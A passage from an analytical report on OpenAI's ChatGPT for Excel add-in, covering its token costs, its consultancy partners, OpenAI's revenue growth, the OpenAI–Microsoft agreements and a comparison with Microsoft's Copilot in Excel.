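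Because token prices vary by model, OpenAI identifies the add-in's models in its credit price list, though its help article leaves them unclear. The default is now GPT-5.6 Sol where available, and users may also be able to choose the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna or the more powerful GPT-6 Astra. Test results for GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore a better guide to the current add-in than those for GPT-5.4, though the add-in's harness may still limit the model's performance.

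Suppose an analyst asks ChatGPT to add a sheet with a pessimistic case to a medium-sized workbook. ChatGPT reads 60,000 tokens of new input and 200,000 tokens of cached input, then writes 10,000 tokens. Cached input is material ChatGPT has already processed, and it costs a tenth as much per token as new input. The dollar prices come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* as of late November.

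| Tokens | Number | Credits per million | Credits | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 60,000 | 100 | 6 | $4.00 | $0.24 |
| Cached input | 200,000 | 10 | 2 | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Output | 10,000 | 500 | 5 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Total | 270,000 | | 13 | | $0.52 |

The two price lists imply that a credit is worth about 4 cents. Thirteen credits is within the range of 5 to 20 that OpenAI considers typical for an Excel message. With GPT-6 Astra, the same tokens would cost $1.30. A bank that requires OpenAI to process its data in a particular region pays 10% more.

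These are small sums for a bank. OpenAI paid former bankers $150 an hour to build training models. At that rate, 52 cents covers about 12 seconds of a banker's time, while ten minutes spent checking the new sheet would cost $25. The quality of the draft therefore affects the bank's total cost far more than the price of the tokens does.

PowerPoint work costs more than Excel work. OpenAI's price list gives 10 to 50 credits for a typical PowerPoint task, while its *ChatGPT for PowerPoint* still gives 20 to 110. The higher range probably predates a price cut.

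The same request can cost less in ChatGPT Work, where customers can use GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer model that the add-in does not offer. The same number of tokens would cost $0.24, less than half the add-in's default price, though the actual saving could be larger or smaller because the models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job. This suggests that the add-in is not the centre of OpenAI's workplace plans, since a central product would probably get the newer and cheaper model at least as soon as ChatGPT Work did.

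### What the consultancies are for

In its launch post, OpenAI told Enterprise customers they could build with OpenAI directly or work with "experienced partners", and named Accenture, Bain, Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey and PwC. The partners' job is to fit AI into a customer's existing data, software and ways of working.

A bank can install the add-in without McKinsey, but it might well want help with tasks such as connecting ChatGPT to an internal database of past deals, creating skills that match the bank's house style, deciding which teams get access and training several thousand people. The consultancies already advise the executives who would approve such a project, which helps OpenAI reach companies where it has few contacts.

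OpenAI didn't describe any project in which one of the five had deployed the Excel add-in, so the list is evidence of OpenAI's sales plans, not of results. Consultancies also earn fees from putting AI in place, so one may be the wrong firm to ask whether a bank should introduce ChatGPT, even if it gives good advice on how to do it.

### Where OpenAI's growth came from

OpenAI needs money from business customers. According to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), the company's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss also rose, to $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

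Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The revenue gap may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a cloud company sold $100 of AI services and kept $20, Anthropic's method would give $100 in revenue and OpenAI's would give $80. This difference in how they count revenue probably doesn't explain such a large gap in losses.

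Businesses supplied about 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of the year. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that they now supplied most of it, months earlier than OpenAI had expected, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. In November she said revenue was split evenly between businesses and consumers. She also said that the enterprise business had doubled in a quarter while consumer sales grew 20%, according to 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

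The November figures are consistent with each other. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion. If enterprise sales doubled, consumer sales grew 20% and the total reached $10 billion, then enterprise sales rose from about $2.45 billion to $4.9 billion and consumer sales from about $4.25 billion to $5.1 billion, which is almost an even split. Friar's August statement is harder to reconcile with this calculation, which puts the enterprise share at only 37% in the second quarter. She may have been using a different measure, such as the latest month's revenue.

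Friar's reported remarks in November include a figure for consumer subscribers, more than 100 million, but none for business customers. She said that sales to small and medium-sized firms grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

### A new strategy or another sales channel?

OpenAI turned towards businesses in 2026, as EMARKETER and TechInformed noticed in March. The add-in was an early and visible part of that change, but it is much less likely that the add-in caused it or that OpenAI's plans depend on the add-in.

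OpenAI's leaders attribute the company's growth to products other than ChatGPT for Excel. Friar credited programming and cybersecurity tools, along with assistants such as Dots, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the first half of the year difficult. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) dates the recovery to GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, which both arrived after the add-in's general release. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the recovery to new models, steep price cuts and agents. *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI was promoting Codex in November to win business customers from Anthropic.

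OpenAI released the add-in to everyone in the second quarter, when its revenue grew by only 18%. The add-in could hardly have added much revenue then, because firms were using it free for most of the quarter. Growth jumped in the third quarter, the first full quarter after the free preview ended, but OpenAI also released ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the add-in may not explain the increase.

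By a rough calculation, the add-in alone would need about 154,000 heavy users, paying for every request, to supply even 1% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. This assumes that each user is an analyst who makes twenty 52-cent requests on each of 250 working days, which would bring OpenAI $2,600 a year, or $650 a quarter. That many users is possible, since ChatGPT has 1.2 billion a week, but OpenAI has published nothing to suggest the add-in has them.

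The add-in may be worth more to OpenAI than its direct sales suggest. An analyst might try it free at home, ask for it at work and help persuade a bank to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but OpenAI's accounts would show only the Enterprise contract. This is a sensible reason for OpenAI to offer limited free use, while Anthropic reserves its own add-in for paying customers. OpenAI hasn't said how many Enterprise customers started with the add-in, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

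Friar is already looking to a different sales channel for 2027. She said Anthropic's success with businesses had shown her the value of selling through several cloud companies, and that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held it back from doing the same.

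## What agreements and products show about OpenAI and Microsoft

The contract that Friar said had held OpenAI back was already looser when she spoke in November. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through any cloud company. But it is still closely tied to Microsoft, which has several conflicting interests when an analyst opens ChatGPT in Excel.

Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, rents it computing power and holds a licence to use its models. It also owns Excel, runs the marketplace that lists OpenAI's add-in and sells Copilot in Excel, an AI assistant that does much the same job. If a bank pays for ChatGPT, Microsoft gains as a shareholder but may lose a Copilot customer.

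### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay shareholders but also commits to a public purpose. Microsoft (2025) announced that it held about 27% of the new company, counting all securities that could turn into shares, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion.

Microsoft's stake has since shrunk as OpenAI has raised money from other investors. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American securities regulator, puts it at about 25%. Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing, has completed a $50 billion investment for roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

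The October agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced simpler terms in what appears to be the latest amendment.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
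| Sale of OpenAI's API through other clouds | Only to US national security customers until AGI | Allowed |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | In force | Ended |
| OpenAI's purchases from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | An additional $250 billion | No change announced |

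OpenAI used its new freedom in September, when it announced that it would sell GPT-6 Astra through its own API, Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service. The October terms would have barred it from offering the model to ordinary customers through Amazon. Microsoft kept the right to have OpenAI's products first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. But OpenAI promised Astra on both clouds within the same few days, so any head start was probably short.

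Microsoft gave up exclusivity but gained more certainty about OpenAI's payments. Under the October terms, those payments would have ended if the panel agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to claim AGI early. The payments now continue through 2030 whatever OpenAI's models can do, although the cap could end them sooner. Investors seem to have thought Microsoft got the worse of the deal. Its shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, while shares in Amazon and Google's owner, Alphabet, rose slightly.

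The revenue-share percentage and the cap are the main unknowns. Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump* (2026) noted in January that neither company publishes detailed revenue-sharing terms, and the April announcement doesn't give either number. If OpenAI reaches the cap in 2028, for example, Microsoft will get no share of the revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions sold after that.

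### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. That is almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft has committed to invest in OpenAI. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplied more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is growing quickly. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it reached $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than the company made from Xbox. OpenAI earned about the same amount from its own customers that quarter.

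At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, making Microsoft a creditor as well as a supplier. OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses. Much of Microsoft's expected income from OpenAI is also years away. Even if all $10 billion a quarter went towards the additional $250 billion of Azure purchases, OpenAI would need more than six years to complete them.

Microsoft also reported a net gain of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investment for the year, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. OpenAI did not suddenly become profitable. The gain came mainly from dilution, which can increase the value of a stake even as the percentage falls. Suppose a shareholder owns 30% of a company with net assets of 100, and new investors put in another 100 for a sixth of the shares. The original shareholder now owns 25% of 200, so the stake's book value rises from 30 to 50. (Microsoft's actual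 calculation is more complicated, because its rights differ from those of an ordinary shareholder.)

The Excel add-in can therefore benefit Microsoft before it makes a profit, if it helps persuade investors that OpenAI can win banks as customers. Microsoft also gains from Anthropic's success. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's Anthropic stake in the quarter to June.

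### Copilot in Excel

Copilot in Excel began as Microsoft's way of selling OpenAI's technology to office workers, but it now also uses Anthropic's models. Like OpenAI's add-in, it works as an agent that can make many edits in response to one request.

On 25 June 2026, Microsoft released features for finance teams, many of which resemble those OpenAI had added to its own product in April. Copilot gained ready-made skills for jobs such as building a discounted cash flow model, closing the books and explaining differences from a budget. Firms can also write their own skills as text files and save them in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

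Workbook rules are a more original idea. A team records its conventions for structure, names and formulas on a sheet inside the workbook, so the rules stay with the file. The small company's workbook could have a rule that every calculated cell must contain a formula, and a colleague who opened the file next month would not have to remember to ask Copilot for that. ChatGPT could probably read the same sheet, since its add-in can read the workbook, but the user might have to tell it to follow the rules.

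Two other features help a reviewer. Before editing, Copilot can present a plan that lists the sheets, ranges, formulas and assumptions it would change. Afterwards, Excel's Show Changes pane lists each edit under Copilot's name, alongside colleagues' edits. A reviewer could use the pane to confirm that Copilot had entered a hardcoded value, but would first have to notice the value.

In the same release, Microsoft added S&P Global, Daloopa, PitchBook, Morningstar and CB Insights to Copilot's financial data sources, with FactSet in preview. LSEG and Moody's had been available since May. Some of these sources require a separate subscription.

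Microsoft says its finance department uses Copilot in Excel and that it tests the product on cases from the Financial Modeling Institute. Both are sensible ways to find faults, but the announcement contains no scores, so a bank can't tell from it how often Copilot produces a correct workbook.

The latest update came on 24 November. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)* (2026), new accounting skills can reconcile accounts and draft journal entries, which record transactions in a company's books. Only members of Frontier, an early-access programme, can use these skills. Copilot can now also answer questions about workbooks that the user isn't allowed to edit. For people testing early versions, Excel for Windows has begun grouping Copilot's edits into summary cards. These should make long lists of changes easier to read, but a reviewer who reads only the summary could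 miss one bad cell among hundreds.

### How the two assistants compare

| | ChatGPT for Excel | Copilot in Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every ChatGPT plan, including Free | Microsoft 365 Copilot customers for the finance features |
| Other programs | PowerPoint, Word and a version for Google Sheets | Microsoft's own programs |
| Financial data | Connections including S&P Global, LSEG and Daloopa | Eight named providers, including the same three |
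| The firm's own information | Apps that the firm connects to ChatGPT | Documents, emails and meetings in Microsoft 365, and the firm's other connections |
| OpenAI models | GPT-5.6 Sol by default, with some choice | GPT-6.2 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in early access |
| Anthropic models | None | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in early access |
| Charging | Limited free use, then subscriptions and credits | Subscription per user, with credits for some models |

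Microsoft's Copilot offers GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than any in OpenAI's own add-in. That doesn't necessarily mean Copilot builds better workbooks, and Ankura's and Farre's small trials reached different conclusions about which assistant is better.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that 90% of Copilot queries use an automatic mode that sends each task to the model with the best mix of quality, speed and cost (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). This is convenient for analysts but makes it harder for a bank to test the assistant before approving it, because the same request may go to a different model next month. Where Copilot lets users pick a model, the bank can test that one.

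Neither product has a clear lead in financial data, and Kensho built the S&P Global connection for both. Copilot's more distinctive advantage is its access to the firm's Microsoft 365 files and messages. If the small company's manager agreed to 3% growth in a meeting, Copilot may be able to find the notes. A firm can also connect ChatGPT to its own systems, but someone has to set up and approve the connection.

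OpenAI's clearest advantage is free access, whereas employers usually have to buy Copilot. A bank may also prefer an assistant that works in both Excel and Google Sheets.

The price comparison depends on what a bank already buys. Microsoft's finance announcement doesn't list a price for Copilot, but Microsoft includes it in a bundle called E7, whose customers include the asset manager BlackRock. For a firm with E7, ordinary use of Copilot in Excel costs nothing extra, while ChatGPT Enterprise would be a new expense. The reverse is true for a bank that already pays for ChatGPT Enterprise. Heavier work may cost extra in both products. For example, Copilot's Astra and Claude models appear in Excel only if an administrator has turned on usage-based billing and allocated credits.

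### Who gets paid

Suppose two analysts at the same bank each ask for a pessimistic case in the small company's workbook. One uses Copilot with an OpenAI model, and the other uses ChatGPT for Excel.

| Item | Copilot | ChatGPT for Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | The bank pays Microsoft | The bank pays Microsoft |
| Assistant | The bank pays Microsoft | The bank pays OpenAI |
| Language model | Microsoft uses its licence and pays OpenAI no revenue share. Any other payment is unknown | OpenAI uses its own model |
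| Computing | Microsoft bears the cost | OpenAI bears the cost and pays its cloud suppliers. Microsoft's part is unknown |
| Revenue share | None to OpenAI | OpenAI pays Microsoft an unknown percentage until 2030 or the cap |

OpenAI may earn nothing when the first analyst uses Copilot, even if Copilot is using OpenAI's model. Before April, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of its revenue, but it's unclear from the announcement which sales this covered. Microsoft has also been adapting OpenAI's technology to reduce its own costs, and on its April earnings call it gave Copilot's multi-step search for information as an example.

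If the first analyst chooses Claude, Microsoft presumably has to pay Anthropic, on terms it hasn't disclosed, so OpenAI's models may be more profitable for Microsoft. Microsoft also has its own models, which Nadella said should match the leading ones within three to six months at a fraction of the training cost. Over time, Microsoft could use them for routine spreadsheet work and save the more expensive models for hard tasks.

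The second analyst's request might cost the bank 52 cents, as in the earlier example. If OpenAI shared 10% of that revenue with Microsoft, an invented figure, Microsoft would receive about 5 cents. Microsoft would receive more if OpenAI ran the request on Azure, but OpenAI can use other clouds and hasn't disclosed where it runs the add-in's requests. The revenue share also may not cover every ChatGPT subscription and credit.

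Users sign in with an OpenAI account, and the only payment detail in the OpenAI listing is that "additional purchase may be required." This suggests that customers pay OpenAI directly, but Microsoft might also charge OpenAI for its place in the marketplace.

### Microsoft's power over Excel

Microsoft can favour Copilot without banning OpenAI's add-in, because it decides what users see in Excel and what outside software can do there. Until 2025, for example, an edit by an outside add-in erased the workbook's undo history, which OpenAI could not have fixed by improving its model.

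Copilot's placement in Excel is another advantage for Microsoft. When a formula fails, Excel for Windows now shows a card that explains the error and, for some errors, includes a "Fix this error" button that opens Copilot. OpenAI recommends its add-in for the same repair, but users have to open a panel and type a request, so many analysts will use the button instead.

Excel may also make Copilot's edits easier to audit than ChatGPT's. Microsoft has said the Show Changes pane labels Copilot's edits, but neither its June nor its November announcement mentions a label for edits by outside add-ins. If Excel records ChatGPT's edits under the analyst's name, a bank that needs to know which changes AI made has a reason to prefer Copilot.

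A marketplace rule could favour Copilot more directly, for instance by limiting what a competing assistant may do. OpenAI's listing and the April announcement contain no such rule, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because Microsoft would more likely put one in its developer policies or in an unpublished contract. Microsoft has not shut out OpenAI's add-in outright, since the marketplace carries it.

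Microsoft has good reasons to leave the add-in alone. Its customers pay for Excel partly because so much other software works with it, and a bank that had trained its staff on ChatGPT would be angry to lose the add-in. Microsoft also welcomes rival products on GitHub, its service for storing and sharing code. Nadella told investors that all the major coding agents now work there, although Microsoft sells its own coding assistant.

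Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's products as well as its models, so it could extend to the technology behind ChatGPT for Excel, though neither company has confirmed this. If it does, Microsoft could build OpenAI's better ideas into Copilot instead of obstructing the add-in.

### Does the add-in harm Microsoft?

The add-in could harm Microsoft by taking customers from Copilot. Microsoft's annual report lists "AI-first application companies" among the competitors to Office, which includes Excel. OpenAI fits that description, though the report doesn't name it there.

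OpenAI's add-in has not obviously hurt Microsoft's results so far. In the quarter to September, the first full quarter after the add-in's general release, Copilot's daily users rose by nearly 50% from the previous quarter, and its revenue growth accelerated. Truist Financial, an American bank, was among the customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats.

These figures cover Copilot as a whole, and the Excel part could have done worse. Copilot might also have grown faster without competition from ChatGPT. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, confirmed that the company had not updated its "Copilot number" that quarter, which is a small reason for doubt because companies usually like to publish flattering figures. Hood also reported weaker sales of some other Microsoft 365 subscriptions, but she blamed Microsoft's own sales work, and no evidence links this weakness to OpenAI.

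The add-in could also help Microsoft by keeping people in Excel. OpenAI's other products, such as ChatGPT Work, give analysts reasons to leave, but an analyst who uses the add-in still needs Excel and still sees Copilot's buttons.

This benefit is probably small for now, because banks have too many workbooks to abandon Excel quickly. Paid business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 grew 5% over the year, mainly among smaller firms and frontline workers. That growth gives no sign that businesses are leaving Office in general, but it is weak evidence about bankers.

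An invented example shows what the financial effect depends on. Suppose a bank spends 100 a year on an assistant, and Microsoft spends 30 to provide the computing. If the bank buys ChatGPT instead of Copilot, OpenAI pays Microsoft 40 for that computing and 10 as a share of revenue.

| | Bank buys Copilot | Bank buys ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue from the assistant | 100 | 0 |
| Revenue share from OpenAI | 0 | 10 |
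| Azure revenue from OpenAI | 0 | 40 |
| Microsoft's computing cost | 30 | 30 |
| Left for Microsoft | 70 | 20 |

Microsoft gains 20 if the bank would never have bought Copilot and loses 50 if it would have. With ten such ChatGPT customers, Microsoft gains overall if no more than two would otherwise have bought Copilot.

The true threshold may be lower. Hood said that demand for Azure exceeds supply, so Microsoft could probably sell the same computing to someone else for 40. Counting that lost sale as the cost of computing leaves Microsoft with 60 from Copilot and 10 from ChatGPT. Microsoft would then earn less overall if more than one in six ChatGPT customers were lost Copilot customers. It would also lose the 10 once OpenAI reaches the revenue-share cap.

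Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduces the loss when OpenAI takes a sale from Copilot, but is unlikely to remove it. Microsoft loses the whole sale and gets a quarter of it back through the stake, so its value would rise only if investors thought a dollar of OpenAI's sales was worth more than four times as much as a dollar of Copilot's. When OpenAI wins a customer that Microsoft would never have had, Microsoft gains through its stake without losing a sale.

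All these effects are tiny at the add-in's likely size. Even the 154,000 heavy users in the earlier calculation would bring OpenAI only about $100 million a quarter, equal to roughly 0.1% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's Azure bill matters far more to Microsoft, so Microsoft has a strong reason not to start a dispute over the add-in.

The greater danger to Microsoft is that office workers could get used to starting every task in ChatGPT because of the add-in. Nadella calls Copilot "the new OS for work", while OpenAI hopes ChatGPT will be the one product a bank needs. Discussing coding assistants in October, Nadella said customers should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete "not once a quarter, but for every task". Under that arrangement, Microsoft keeps the customer while the AI companies compete to supply the model. ChatGPT for Excel gives OpenAI its own relationship with the customer inside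 Microsoft's spreadsheet.
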